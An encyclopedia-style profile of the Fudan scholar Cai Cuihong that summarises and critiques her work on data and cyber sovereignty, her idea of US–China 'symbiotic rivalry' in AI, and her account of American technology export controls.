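# Cai Cuihong on AI Governance and US–China Technology Rivalry

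## Cai Cuihong's career and her work on the internet and sovereignty

Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) is a scholar of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai. She studies the internet, and more recently artificial intelligence, as matters of power between states, chiefly China and the United States. Her first paper on networks and world politics came out in 2001, and she has since written seven books. In her work on AI, she describes the two countries as being in a "symbiotic rivalry", meaning that they compete while sharing supply chains and risks. She proposes limiting the competition with a few common rules, which she calls a "managed contest". Before developing these ideas, she spent two decades studying what authority a state has over the networks and data inside its borders, and what happens to that authority when the data leave.

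### Posts, funding and public role

Cai trained first as a scientist, taking degrees in biophysics in 1993 and 1996, according to Fudan University's *CAI Cuihong* (2022), a staff page with entries up to August 2026. She worked in the university's Foreign Affairs Office from 1996 to 2001 and completed a doctorate in international relations at Fudan in 2002. She also holds a degree in English and has been a visiting scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology (2002), the University of California, Berkeley (2007) and Yale (2026). An older biography, Fudan University's *Cai Cuihong*, adds that in 2007 she was an invited fellow in a programme on American national security sponsored by the US State Department.

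Fudan University's Institute of International Studies lists Cai as a professor in its Center for American Studies, and her articles give sometimes the institute and sometimes the center as her affiliation. She is also deputy director of the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Fudan lists four areas of work for that center: rules and institutions for AI, technical foundations and tools, capacity building and public goods, and "Global AI Agenda-Setting and International Communication", which sounds as much like advocacy as research.

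Her ties to Chinese policy are easy to document. Her 2014 and 2020 papers on data both acknowledge grants from the state's National Social Science Fund, and the 2014 paper also acknowledges a Shanghai municipal grant. The Institute describes itself as a key partner of the Foreign Ministry for policy research from 2025 to 2027. According to her Chinese CV, Fudan University's *蔡翠红* (2022), *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran her article on international AI governance at the top of its theory page on 3 March 2025, under a heading about studying Xi Jinping's thought. *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an article of hers against "digital hegemony" in 2026. None of this makes her a government spokeswoman, but party editors do find her views fit to print. The few passages where she says something awkward for a government, including her own, therefore deserve particular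 attention, and most of them are in her older papers.

She also writes for foreign readers, with regular columns in *China Daily* and an article, *US-China Cyber Relations* (2022), in the journal of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai. There is little evidence that she takes part in Track II dialogues, the unofficial meetings at which experts from rival states talk without binding their governments. Neither of her long CVs lists one. The closest recorded event is the Berlin Conference on Asian Security in June 2015, where she presented a paper on Chinese ideas of cybersecurity, according to Fudan University's notice of the conference (2015). She wrote a chapter on AI and strategic stability for a 2019 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The conference and chapter show that she has foreign colleagues, but not that she takes part in back-channel diplomacy.

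### From American politics to data

Cai's early work focused on the United States. In 2002 she published one paper on the internet and the transparency of American diplomacy and another on American information security. Her first book, *Internet and International Politics* (Academia Press, 2003), broadened her focus to relations between states, and *U.S. National Information Security Strategy* (Academia Press, 2009) returned to American policy. A 2011 paper used the WikiLeaks disclosures to study the limits and legal foundations of freedom of information in the United States. By 2015 she was writing about the internet as a means of spreading American ideology. That year Current Affairs Press published her third book, *Political Development in the Cyber Age*, which won a second prize in Shanghai's awards for philosophy and social science.

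Her later work developed this in two directions, US–China relations and rules for the world's networks. *Cyber Politics in US–China Relations* (Cai 2021), World Scientific's translation of a book that Fudan University Press published in 2019, examines the two countries' disputes over network security, governance, ideology and power in cyberspace. It looks for their causes in strategy, trust and the way each side talks about the other. On global rules, she set out Chinese principles for English-speaking readers in *China and Global Cyber Governance* (2018), and Fudan University Press published her book *Global Cyber Governance* in 2024. In *系统性困境与方向选择* ("Systematic Predicament and Path Selection"), Cai and Zhang (2023) argued that progress on such rules had slowed because states were forming blocs, treating more questions as matters of security and fragmenting the rules, while existing institutions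 no longer fitted the problems. They wanted China both to mediate between the camps and to help make the rules. These roles are in tension, because promoting its own preferences could cost China the trust it needs from both camps to mediate.

The concept of data sovereignty links these strands of Cai's work. She published an article on data sovereignty in the age of cloud computing in *Contemporary International Relations* at the end of 2013, and developed the idea a few months later in *国际关系中的大数据变革及其挑战* ("Connotations and Challenges of Big Data in International Relations") (Cai 2014). She was writing after the PRISM affair, the disclosure in June 2013 that American intelligence collected data through large internet companies. She starts by distinguishing data from information. Data are information in its raw state and include far more, so a state that protects only its information protects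 too little. She expected control of data to become the next field of contest between great powers after land, sea and air.

Much of the paper is about inequality. Following the media theorist Lev Manovich, Cai divides people into those who create data, those with the means to collect it, and a very small group able to analyse it, who in practice set the rules for everyone else. She applies the same division to countries. By her figures, American sites made up more than two-thirds of the world's fifty leading websites and Chinese sites about 16 percent, so American companies gathered most of the data that people around the world produced, a situation she calls "data hegemony".

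Cai argued that cloud computing made matters worse. Providers move customers' files among data centres in several countries to save money or time, so customers cannot tell where their files are, and a government that forbids their export has no easy way to enforce the ban. The USA PATRIOT Act, a security law that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the American government obtain data from any centre on American soil or from any American company, and the person concerned might never know. Cai considered this lawful access by a third party, more than theft, the greatest danger that big data posed to national security.

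She also wrote that states have a "natural" interest in controlling data, which they use to maintain their authority, legitimacy and sovereignty. She drew on Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, roughly the techniques a government uses to know its population and so steer it. She added that states tend to extend their power into new areas once data reveal activities they had not noticed. Her account covers China as well as the United States.

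### What sovereignty covers

Cyber sovereignty is the claim that a state has authority over the networks, data and online activity within its jurisdiction. In an interview with the student journalist Terry Wu (*AI and New Geopolitics*, 2026), Cai argued that this claim is compatible with global governance, contrary to the common view, because the two work at different levels. Sovereignty determines who is responsible for data and infrastructure inside a border, while global governance coordinates across borders. The hard part of global governance is making different national systems work together. A country can therefore insist on its own authority at home and still agree with others on matters such as a safety standard.

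Chin and Li (2021), in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, compared Chinese policy with that of the European Union. They found that both had adopted the language of sovereignty in response to some of the same problems, but that different strategic aims had led them to very different positions. Cai has co-written two papers on European digital sovereignty, in 2022 and 2026.

Her division into two levels works best for things with a fixed location, such as cables and server farms. Data often have no fixed location, and she spelled out the consequences with Wang Yuanzhi, a research assistant at Fudan's law school, in *全球数据治理* ("Global Data Governance") (Cai and Wang, 2020). They deliberately defined data sovereignty narrowly, as the power of public authority, centred on the state, to control, manage and use the country's data. They set aside a broader definition that includes individuals' sovereignty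 over their own data. Under the narrow definition, a citizen can hold rights against the state but has no share in the sovereignty.

States with this power use it differently. The EU treats personal data protection as a fundamental right, and its General Data Protection Regulation allows transfers abroad when the receiving country protects data adequately. The United States wants data to move as freely as security permits and has written that aim into trade agreements with South Korea and with Mexico and Canada. Russia puts sovereignty first and requires companies to store data at home. The EU and the United States tried twice to bridge their differences with treaty-like arrangements, but the EU's court struck down Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in July 2020. In *Cross-Border Data Regulation in Geopolitical Competition*, Cai and Guo (2023) later attributed such differences to how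 states perceive data and compete for power, in addition to the technological pull that drives the flows themselves.

Cai and Wang proposed conventional remedies between states: talks under the United Nations and regional bodies, special agreements on data, and data clauses in trade deals. Their proposals within states were more inventive. They wanted companies and governments to put personal rights first and normally to obtain informed consent. They also wanted a regulated market where governments, outside emergencies, would buy data like any other customer. They would let governments collect data for strategic planning if nobody could trace it back to a person, with the state paying to anonymize it.

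Some Chinese lawyers think the concept of data sovereignty is less settled than this suggests. Tang Zheng of Wuhan University, in *数据主权的博弈与理论重构* (2025) ("The Contest over Data Sovereignty and Its Theoretical Reconstruction"), calls the theory immature. A state might claim jurisdiction because the data are stored on its territory, because the effects are felt there, because someone acted there, or because it has power over the company that controls the data. Each test is hard to apply when data are scattered and moving, and several states can each meet a different one. Cai's formula that sovereignty settles who has authority inside a border assumes that one can tell which border the data are inside, which by her own 2014 account is often impossible for cloud data.

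By 2026 she was using a wider term, in discussing a position paper that China submitted that July to a new UN mechanism on the security of information technology. *Widening scope of digital and AI governance* (Cai, 2026) compares the paper with two earlier documents. A 2010 white paper, *The Internet in China*, placed the internet under Chinese jurisdiction. The 2017 *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* made sovereignty one of four principles for international cooperation, along with peace, shared governance and shared benefits. The position paper goes further and asserts that each state may choose its own path in AI and other digital technologies, including which products and services it adopts.

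Cai describes this as a move from cyber sovereignty to digital sovereignty, which she divides into three components: autonomy in development, freedom of technological choice, and equal participation in making rules. The new concept is much broader. Another Chinese study, *数字主权与全球数字治理* ("Digital Sovereignty and Global Digital Governance"), uses the same term to mean little more than cyber sovereignty plus data sovereignty, which keeps it close to jurisdiction. Under Cai's definition, a country could have full legal control of its networks and still lack digital sovereignty because a foreign government had cut off its supply of chips or because it had no part in writing the standards.

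Cai adds that sovereignty "requires material capacity". Citing the International Telecommunication Union, she notes that about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. 5G networks covered 55 percent of the world's population, but coverage was 84 percent in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones. She concludes that for many developing countries, autonomy is more a principle than a reality.

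This is the most useful part of the article because it treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. A government with almost no modern network has the right to choose among technologies but few options. It will probably take what a large supplier offers, and Cai names China and the United States as the suppliers whose exports and standards shape everyone else's options. The condition therefore applies to Chinese equipment as much as to American. She accepts this when she writes that the influence of both countries will depend on whether they can offer affordable systems "without foreclosing alternatives". She does not explain how a poor country could tell, before signing, whether an offer would foreclose them.

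### The hybrid model and the charge of control

*Cyber Governance in China: Balancing State Centrism and Collaborative Dynamics*, which Routledge published in August 2025, sets out Cai's account of how China governs its own networks. She summarised it to Wu as a hybrid model in which central authorities set strategy and private platforms and other actors carry out much of it. The state keeps what she calls a "sovereign anchor", and the companies supply the flexibility that a ministry lacks. Under this model, Chinese providers of generative AI must often pass security and content checks before a full release, whereas American firms tend to release a product first and meet regulation later.

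This is a better description than that of a single all-powerful censor. It is also useful to foreigners, who can look for partners and common standards at the level where companies do the work. In *Cyberspace Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) she extended the division of labour to machines. AI systems would detect problems and respond first, while people would still set values, make rules and bear final accountability. In a hybrid system, those people could be officials, a platform's compliance staff or both, and the two groups answer to different superiors.

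Censorship is the hardest test of Cai's concept of sovereignty. Suppose a government blocks a foreign social network and orders domestic platforms to delete criticism of its leaders. Cai's definition settles the question of authority almost immediately in the government's favor, since the users and the domestic platforms are inside its borders. The wider concept of 2026 strengthens the government's case. It assigns freedom of technological choice to states, so a government that refuses a foreign service is exercising that freedom, while the citizens who wanted the service have no such freedom under the concept. The government could even draw a respectable motive from her 2014 arguments, because the blocked company might well be American and might well be sending data to the United States.

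A defender can reply that this is not a fault in the concept, since someone can accept that France has jurisdiction over networks in France without approving of every French law. Sovereignty determines who makes a decision, and people must judge that decision by some other principle, such as human rights or a constitution. This reasoning is sound, but in practice governments often invoke sovereignty to keep outsiders from judging their decisions. Cai names no case, in the interview or in the *China Daily* article, where that use of sovereignty would be wrong.

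In their 2020 paper, Cai and Wang acknowledge that state power over data can clash with individual rights, and that officials may gather personal data in secret. They would let a state override consent only if there were a substantial threat to national security, or if delay would seriously harm the public interest. Even then, the state would have to act proportionately, compensate for the loss and follow due process. If the same conditions applied to speech and online access, a blanket ban on a social network would be hard to justify as proportionate, as would an order to delete mere criticism as a response to a substantial threat.

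However, Cai and Wang did not carry them over. They wrote about data collection and left open who decides whether a threat is substantial. If the government decides, the limit depends on its own restraint. Their examples of governments abusing the power, the PATRIOT Act and PRISM, are both American. They do concede that the boundaries of state power over data still need clarifying, which is notable in a state-funded journal article. The study *数字主权与全球数字治理* discusses the same gap from China's side and warns that misuse of digital sovereignty could bring excessive regulation and hasten Western decoupling from China.

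Western critics argue that the Chinese model exists for control and surveillance, and that talk of sovereignty is the justification. When Wu put a mild form of this criticism to her, Cai answered that it captures "a real facet of the system" but is "analytically insufficient". She prefers to describe the model as coordinated governance with several objectives, in which the state balances security against technological capability and uses regulation as a tool of industrial policy. As evidence, she cited China's 4.8 million 5G base stations, about 60 percent of the world's total, and a digital economy that has contributed roughly 40 percent of the country's GDP in recent years.

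She is right that control alone explains too little. A state that cared only about surveillance would have no obvious reason to tie its platforms to manufacturing and logistics, and a foreign official who expected only censorship from Beijing would misread much of its technology policy. But the evidence does not answer the criticism. China's ability to build networks is not in dispute, and a state that can build them at that scale can also watch them at that scale. Her own 2014 paper observed that the monitoring built into big data leads people to police themselves, which strengthens existing inequalities of power, though she made the point in general terms and did not apply it to China.

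Another difficulty is that balancing several objectives depends on which ones are included and how much each one counts. The objectives Cai named to Wu were security, technological capability, growth and stability. She did not list free expression or privacy, although she and Wang had put personal rights first six years earlier. If a Chinese platform deletes a user's post, the user will want to know who ordered the deletion and where to appeal. Cai's account of the hybrid model explains why the platform did the deleting, but does not answer those questions.

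## AI and the risk of conflict between China and the United States

Cai's work on AI concerns what states can do to each other, whereas her work on sovereignty concerns what a state may do inside its borders. Her main question about AI is whether it makes war between China and the United States more likely. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, Cai (2025) argues that it makes war more likely in some ways and less likely in others. She expects the two countries to compete hard for a long time, but she rejects the idea that their positions in the world must lead them to war.

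The trap in her title comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who argues that when a rising power threatens to displace an established one, the pressures on both draw them towards war. He named it after Thucydides, the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison counted sixteen such rivalries over five centuries, twelve of which ended in war.

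Cai had approached the question more narrowly the year before. *International Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined AI in terms of power relations between states. In *Escaping the Trap* (2024), Cai and Zhang Luyao argued that AI changes the arms race itself, because information travels faster and governments have to recalculate the costs and benefits of arming. The 2025 paper covers the whole US–China relationship, including trade, research and propaganda.

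### Empowerment and subversion

Cai begins with two effects of AI that operate together. AI gives states more of the kinds of power they have always sought (the empowerment effect), and it weakens the state-centred order in which they use that power (the subversion effect).

Cai's main military example of empowerment is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses machine learning to analyse satellite images. By her figures, it raised the number of targets identified per hour from about 30 to 80. An army that finds targets faster can act faster, so states start competing to make decisions more quickly. Swarms of cheap drones can also wear down an aircraft carrier group or air-defence system that cost far more, which gives medium-sized states a way to challenge large ones. Drones also spare the attacker's own soldiers, which Cai thinks makes it politically easier to use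 force.

Cai argues that computing power, data and algorithms are taking over the economic role of land, labour and natural resources, and that a country's strength depends on how quickly it can turn them into industry. Officials used to rely on surveys and statistics that arrived late, but predictive models let them follow the business cycle, public opinion, health risks and early signs of social conflict almost in real time. Cai counts this as a gain in state capacity and does not discuss what it means for the people being observed.

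Cai's account of subversion starts with war. Conventional wars usually have a recognisable beginning, but deepfakes (fabricated video or audio that seems real) and automated manipulation of opinion can divide a society or disturb an election without any such clear start. States also come to depend on companies for models, data and cloud services. Cai cites the US Army's 2025 agreement with the data-analysis company Palantir, an agreement worth up to $10 billion, and the commercial satellite and cloud firms involved in the war in Ukraine. Rivalry also shifts from territory and weapons towards rules, because whoever sets the standards for AI can shut competitors out of the most valuable parts of the industry.

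Empowerment and subversion overlap more than Cai's scheme allows. The Palantir agreement strengthens the American army, so it would also be a good example of empowerment. The paper discusses competition over rules under subversion and later under empowerment. The categories are more useful as a reminder to look for both effects in every case than as a way to sort cases.

### What the two states compete for

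Cai describes the contest as one over structural power. The British political economist Susan Strange used this term for the power to shape the framework in which others must act, as distinct from the power to force a particular act. For instance, the United States and its allies supply more than 90 percent of high-end chip-making equipment, so they can limit what a Chinese chip company can make without giving it any orders. Cai finds structural power in technical resources, institutions and cognition.

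On technical resources, Cai cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve report that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute, China about 14 percent and the European Union about 4.8 percent. These shares measure hardware, not how well engineers use it. Despite its much smaller share, China has produced DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, open models that Cai ranks with the best in the world. A count by location would also miss any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

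The gap in private investment is wider. In 2024, investors put $109.1 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1, and in 2025 the ratio was about 23 to 1. These figures exclude public money, which is important in China, where the state coordinates data centre construction and several cities give small companies vouchers for computing power. The gap in total spending is therefore probably smaller, though these figures do not show by how much.

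Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey, also counts "notable" models. For 2024 it lists 40 from American institutions and 15 from Chinese ones. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, gives 59 and 35 for 2025. The American lead barely changed, from 25 models to 24, but the ratio of American to Chinese models fell from about 2.7 to 1.7. These counts give a modest advance the same weight as a breakthrough, and they depend on a judgement of which models are notable. According to the 2025 index, the gap between the two countries' models on major benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, shrank from double digits in 2023 to near parity in 2024. China holds about 60 percent of the world's AI patents, although other inventors cite American patents much more often.

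Between 2024 and 2025, the investment ratio roughly doubled while the model ratio fell. An official in Washington who follows the models can see China catching up, while an official in Beijing who follows compute and capital can see the United States pulling away. Because both have good data, it is not possible to tell from any single figure who is ahead, and the mutual fear that Cai goes on to describe is easier to understand.

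The second thing states compete over is institutions. A state that gets its standards adopted early can win markets and build its own values into other countries' systems. In Cai's view, the United States spreads its rules mainly through companies and voluntary frameworks, the European Union through legislation, and China through state planning and digital projects abroad.

Cai uses "cognition" to mean the power to shape how people elsewhere see the world. Training data and design choices reflect the outlook of the society they come from, so a foreign search engine or news feed can filter what its users know. Generative AI, which generates text, images and video, makes false material easy to produce. Governments and private groups can use it for propaganda tailored to particular audiences, to influence elections or to weaken other states' willingness to cooperate. Cai argues that when the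 United States, the EU and China each define "safe" AI or acceptable content, they are competing over how the world understands the technology. She includes China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative in this competition, describing it as an attempt to build a narrative different from the West's.

That is candid, but the category groups very different things. A biased search engine may mislead people without anyone intending it, a deepfake is meant to deceive, and a diplomatic initiative is an open argument that other governments can reject. Cai argues that algorithms shape perceptions, perceptions shape behaviour and behaviour shapes international order, but she measures none of these effects. Her claim that control of narratives matters as much as chips or standards is a hypothesis, and the paper gives much better evidence for the importance of chips.

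### Four pressures and four restraints

Cai sees four ways in which AI makes Allison's trap more dangerous. One is that shifts in relative power that once took decades might take a few years. A lead in AI can compound, because gains in compute, data and models reinforce one another, and it spreads quickly into weapons, finance and government.

The opacity of AI makes those shifts harder to judge. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missiles by satellite and check the numbers under treaties. Nobody can judge an AI model's military value by inspecting it in the same way. Users sometimes do not know what a system is doing, even analysts sometimes cannot work out its inner mechanism, and in some cases an explanation may be impossible in principle. A government that overestimates its rival may strike first out of fear, and one that underestimates it may take risks it would otherwise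 avoid.

Both sides also worry that time is running out. Washington fears losing its lead within years, while Beijing fears that export controls will keep it permanently in a lower position. Each is tempted to act early and to see its own action as defensive.

The fourth pressure is dual use. Software for medical imaging or logistics can be used for reconnaissance or targeting with little change, so a state cannot easily show that its progress is civilian. This creates a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look like threats to another. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, the two countries could "win the race but lose security". Drawing on the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Cai adds that waiting also becomes dangerous if AI tools can cripple an enemy's communications before the fighting starts. Automated decisions could then escalate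 a crisis faster than diplomats can respond.

Cai identifies four restraints that counter these pressures, beginning with the supply chain. American companies design the leading AI chips, a Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and firms in Taiwan and South Korea manufacture the chips. Mainland China refines rare earths, packages and tests chips, and is the largest chip market. A war would damage all of these businesses, and Cai expects governments to weigh that damage before they fight.

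Shared risks are another restraint, because cyberattacks, deepfakes and a loss of control over advanced AI could cross any border. Cai cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which China, the United States and other governments recognised the dangers of the most advanced systems. She also argues that safety work, unlike a new missile, gives a rival less reason for alarm, because it makes a state's models more transparent and easier to control.

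Cai argues that technical communities also help reduce the risk of conflict. Researchers in both countries publish papers, use the same benchmarks and contribute to the same open-source projects, so they know something of each other's abilities and motives. Finally, power over AI is dispersed. Different companies lead in chips, models and applications, and no state controls the whole chain. In her interview with Wu, Cai contrasted this with the nuclear era, when power lay in a few strategic assets.

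Two of these restraints are weaker than they look. Under economic ties, Cai argues that AI's sudden advances undermine the trap because Allison's thesis assumes a slow and steady transfer of power. But she has already listed faster transfers among the causes of conflict. If power shifts faster than the theory assumes, the theory may need changing, but the risk of conflict is no lower. The claim about dispersed power also fits badly with her own figures, which put 74 percent of high-end compute in one country.

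### Symbiotic rivalry

Cai calls the resulting relationship symbiotic rivalry (共生性竞争). The two states keep competing, but within a system of supply chains, security risks and technical communities that both need. Neither wants that system to collapse, which limits how far the competition can go. She notes that *The Economist* had used a similar phrase in a review of the historian Niall Ferguson's book on the two countries' financial ties.

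Cai disagrees with Allison less than her paper suggests. She treats the trap as a claim that war is inevitable, whereas Allison presents it as a strong tendency that some rivals have escaped. Allison sees the danger in the structure of the relationship and leaves it largely to leaders to find a way out. Cai adds that the structure also contains restraints, which would give even leaders with little wisdom or goodwill reasons to hold back.

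Symbiotic rivalry also differs from ordinary economic interdependence, in which two countries lose money if they stop trading. Cai's concept includes dangers that would remain if trade stopped, such as an AI accident that spreads across borders. And she does not expect the ties to make the rivals friendlier, since chips and standards are among the things they are competing over. But she blurs the distinction by using "competitive interdependence" elsewhere in the paper for much the same condition.

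### How well the restraints hold

A state that controls a key point in a shared network can cut others off, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponized interdependence. Cai cites them when she explains how AI strengthens states, but not when she argues that supply chains keep the peace. Her text contains a partial answer, which is that coercion also hurts the state that uses it. American companies lose sales in China, and Chinese competitors such as Huawei have reason to replace them. However, Farrell and Newman's theory is about unequal dependence, and a government may accept a loss if it expects its rival to lose more. Cai's figure of 90 percent for chip-making equipment suggests that Washington could reasonably expect China to lose more.

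Cai does not discuss the standard counterexample of 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite being major trading partners. She could reply that they faced no common danger comparable to runaway AI, and that trade is only one of the restraints she identifies. But Europe also had an international scientific community, and professional ties gave way quickly once the war had started. In October 1914, ninety-three German scholars and artists, including the physicist Max Planck, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct. Cai accepts that politics can split technical communities but still expects them to act as a buffer.

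Another difficulty is that both governments are trying to depend on each other less. Cai replies that neither can do so in the short term, which is plausible for advanced chips. She quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, as evidence that Washington recognizes the harm a full break would do. The commission did warn against complete separation, but it recommended a targeted one, and it reported in 2021, before the American chip restrictions of 2022. Cai herself advises China to build its own chips and models to reduce the risks of dependence. This is sensible for China, but if both countries follow this advice, the economic limit on their rivalry will weaken, and she does not say what would replace it.

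Cai writes that states cannot accurately assess each other's AI, and then that shared research makes their abilities visible. These claims can both be true if they describe different systems. Anyone can test a published model, but military systems and unreleased company models stay hidden. Cai does not make this distinction, and it counts against her conclusion, because the hidden systems are the ones most likely to cause a fatal misjudgement.

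Another, simpler explanation for peace between China and the United States is that both have nuclear weapons. Cai's introduction credits mutually assured destruction with helping great powers avoid direct war, but she leaves it out of her four restraints, so a reader cannot tell how much of the peace she attributes to AI and how much to nuclear weapons. If AI makes deterrence less stable, as she also argues, it could still make war more likely overall. Her paper shows that AI adds reasons for both restraint and fear, but not which are stronger.

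### An alternative based on risk

One way to make progress is to describe different parts of the relationship separately. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University distinguishes four kinds of AI relationship by how much harm the risk involved could do and how easily people can identify it.

| | Serious risk | Limited risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to identify** | Joint control, as with AI and nuclear weapons | Joint development, as with smart factories |
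| **Hard to identify** | Racing and confrontation, as with autonomous weapons | Cautious separation, as with AI's demand for electricity |

The scheme explains why the two governments can discuss AI in nuclear command while racing to build autonomous weapons, a pattern that the term "symbiotic rivalry" only names. Qi also allows for disagreement about how serious a risk is. For example, China and the EU treat data security as more serious than the United States does, which makes common rules harder to reach.

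Qi and Cai disagree about the most serious dangers. Cai expects the possibility of losing control of AI to push the rivals into at least minimal cooperation. That risk is grave but hard to identify in advance, and Qi's scheme associates such risks with racing. On Qi's account, both sides must be able to recognise a shared danger before they will cooperate.

Qi chose cases typical of each type, so they illustrate the theory but do not test it. Before seeing how governments behave, it can also be hard to say whether a risk is easy to identify. Still, the theory has a practical implication that Cai's lacks. Qi argues that relationships can change type as knowledge improves, so better methods for testing AI systems could move a dangerous race towards joint control even if the two governments did not trust each other more.

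## American technology controls and the competition for other countries

American export controls are a hard case for Cai's view that shared supply chains restrain the rivalry. She gave her fullest account of them to the Chinese news site Guancha.cn in August 2026, in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*. She divides the policy into three stages, one for each administration since 2017.

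### Three stages of American policy

During Donald Trump's first term, the American government acted against particular firms and transactions. Cai's main example is the telecommunications company Huawei, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List, a register of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The government also tightened investment screening and export licensing, and extended the reach of its export rules abroad. The American AI Initiative of 2019 was a domestic programme of research funding, open federal data, technical standards and training, and Cai does not count it as a measure against China. Cai argues that officials began in this period to treat China's technical progress as a matter of national security as well as trade.

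The Biden administration tried to control the technologies that limit how capable an AI system can be. In 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips), more manufacturing equipment and software tools. Officials called this "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of critical technologies. Cai objects that the number of controlled technologies kept growing. She is right, but some growth was hard to avoid, because a ban on finished chips achieves little if the buyer can import everything needed to make them.

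In Trump's second term, Cai sees a contest for customers around the world. *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 proposes exporting the whole American technology "stack" to allies and partners: hardware, models, software, applications and standards. As Cai noted in *China Daily*, an executive order that month called for an American AI Exports Program to offer these as packages. She also finds this administration readier to make deals and less bound by rules. Chip sales bear her out. In April 2025 Washington all but banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, and in July it let sales resume if the companies handed over about 15 percent of the revenue, according to Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*. (The second author is Cai Yue of Tongji University, not Cai Cuihong.)

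Cai says that all three administrations have assumed that China is the United States' most important strategic competitor in AI and that advanced computing and chipmaking are vital to national security. Lu and Cai Yue compare the same three administrations and find a similar mix of continuity and change, so Cai Cuihong's account is not unusual among Chinese scholars.

### The "tech war" and decoupling

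Cai's language had been harsher sixteen months earlier. Cai and Wang (2025), in *Leading the tech revolution*, described American policy as close to a "full-fledged tech war". Wang Biye was then a graduate student at Fudan. They identified four offensive tactics:

- Attrition cuts China off from foreign research partners and venture capital.
- Denial uses export controls to keep critical technology out of China.
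- Punishment shuts Chinese products out of markets.
- Risk escalation draws other technological powers into alliances against China.

They attributed these tactics to an overly broad idea of security, in which Washington treats commercial competition as a threat and overrides the market. Lu and Cai Yue call a similar attitude technology nationalism.

Cai and Wang expected the new Trump administration to tighten export controls, market restrictions and alliances. It has not done so consistently. It reversed course on the H20, and *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that it had also held off adding the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. An interagency panel had approved the additions, but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Cai's 2026 description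 of a deal-making administration fits these events better than her 2025 description of a steadily escalating war.

In *Triadic Contest*, Cai (2026) describes the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council as "techno-democratic" groupings that favour American firms. Lu and Cai Yue say the United States uses the "Chip 4" grouping with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to limit mainland China's access to advanced chips. Cai compares the American controls to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted technology sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War.

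Cai argues that the result is decoupling, in which the two countries' technology industries separate into "parallel, mutually exclusive technology stacks". One stack uses Nvidia chips, Amazon and Microsoft clouds, and models from OpenAI and Meta, while the other uses Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and Baidu's models. In practice the stacks are still mixed, which is closer to her own idea of symbiotic rivalry than to a clean division. Chinese laboratories have trained models on Nvidia chips in other countries, and American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap.

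### Divisions inside the United States

Cai warns her Chinese readers against sorting Americans into hawks and doves. Both parties want to beat China in AI, but Republicans fear that early regulation will slow American firms, while Democrats fear that unregulated AI will cause a public backlash and damage innovation later.

US government departments view technology controls differently because they have different jobs. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies plan for the worst case, so they lean towards restricting a technology early. The Treasury considers whether American capital is helping China and whether sanctions would harm ordinary business. The Commerce Department weighs China's military gains against lost sales and the risk that China will develop its own substitutes faster. The State Department has to find out whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea will cooperate.

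Companies' positions mostly follow their business models. Nvidia wants controls on only the most advanced chips, because lost sales help Chinese competitors. Anthropic supports strict chip controls and wants to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Meta prefers open models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued against banning Chinese ones. Start-ups worry that only large companies could afford to comply with complex safety rules.

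Cai describes the public mood as "use, anxiety and distrust". She interprets protests against data centres as disputes about water, electricity bills and who benefits, rather than a rejection of AI. She notes that local opponents of one project in Utah were accused of links to China, and that the accusers later admitted they had no evidence.

Cai's list of departmental priorities is a good guide to what each department wants, but less useful for predicting which will prevail. In the DeepSeek case, the panel had already agreed, and the reported reason for the delay was the relationship with Beijing, which is not on her list. Her remark about wide executive discretion explains the outcome better.

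### A possible ban on Chinese models

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Within days, parts of the Trump administration were reviving efforts to impose de facto bans on such models, according to an Axios report cited in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

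Cai predicted that Washington could exclude Chinese models without announcing a ban, by using procurement rules, the Entity List, legal liability, security warnings and public pressure to make them too risky for American firms. She was partly right. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had neither blacklisted the open-weight developers nor imposed a blanket ban. The American response did include procurement bans, but it also included technical defences against distillation, which the AI companies built themselves and Cai had not predicted.

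A complete ban would be difficult to enforce, and Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make enforcement almost impossible. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. A government cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded, although it can tell a cloud company to stop hosting the model.

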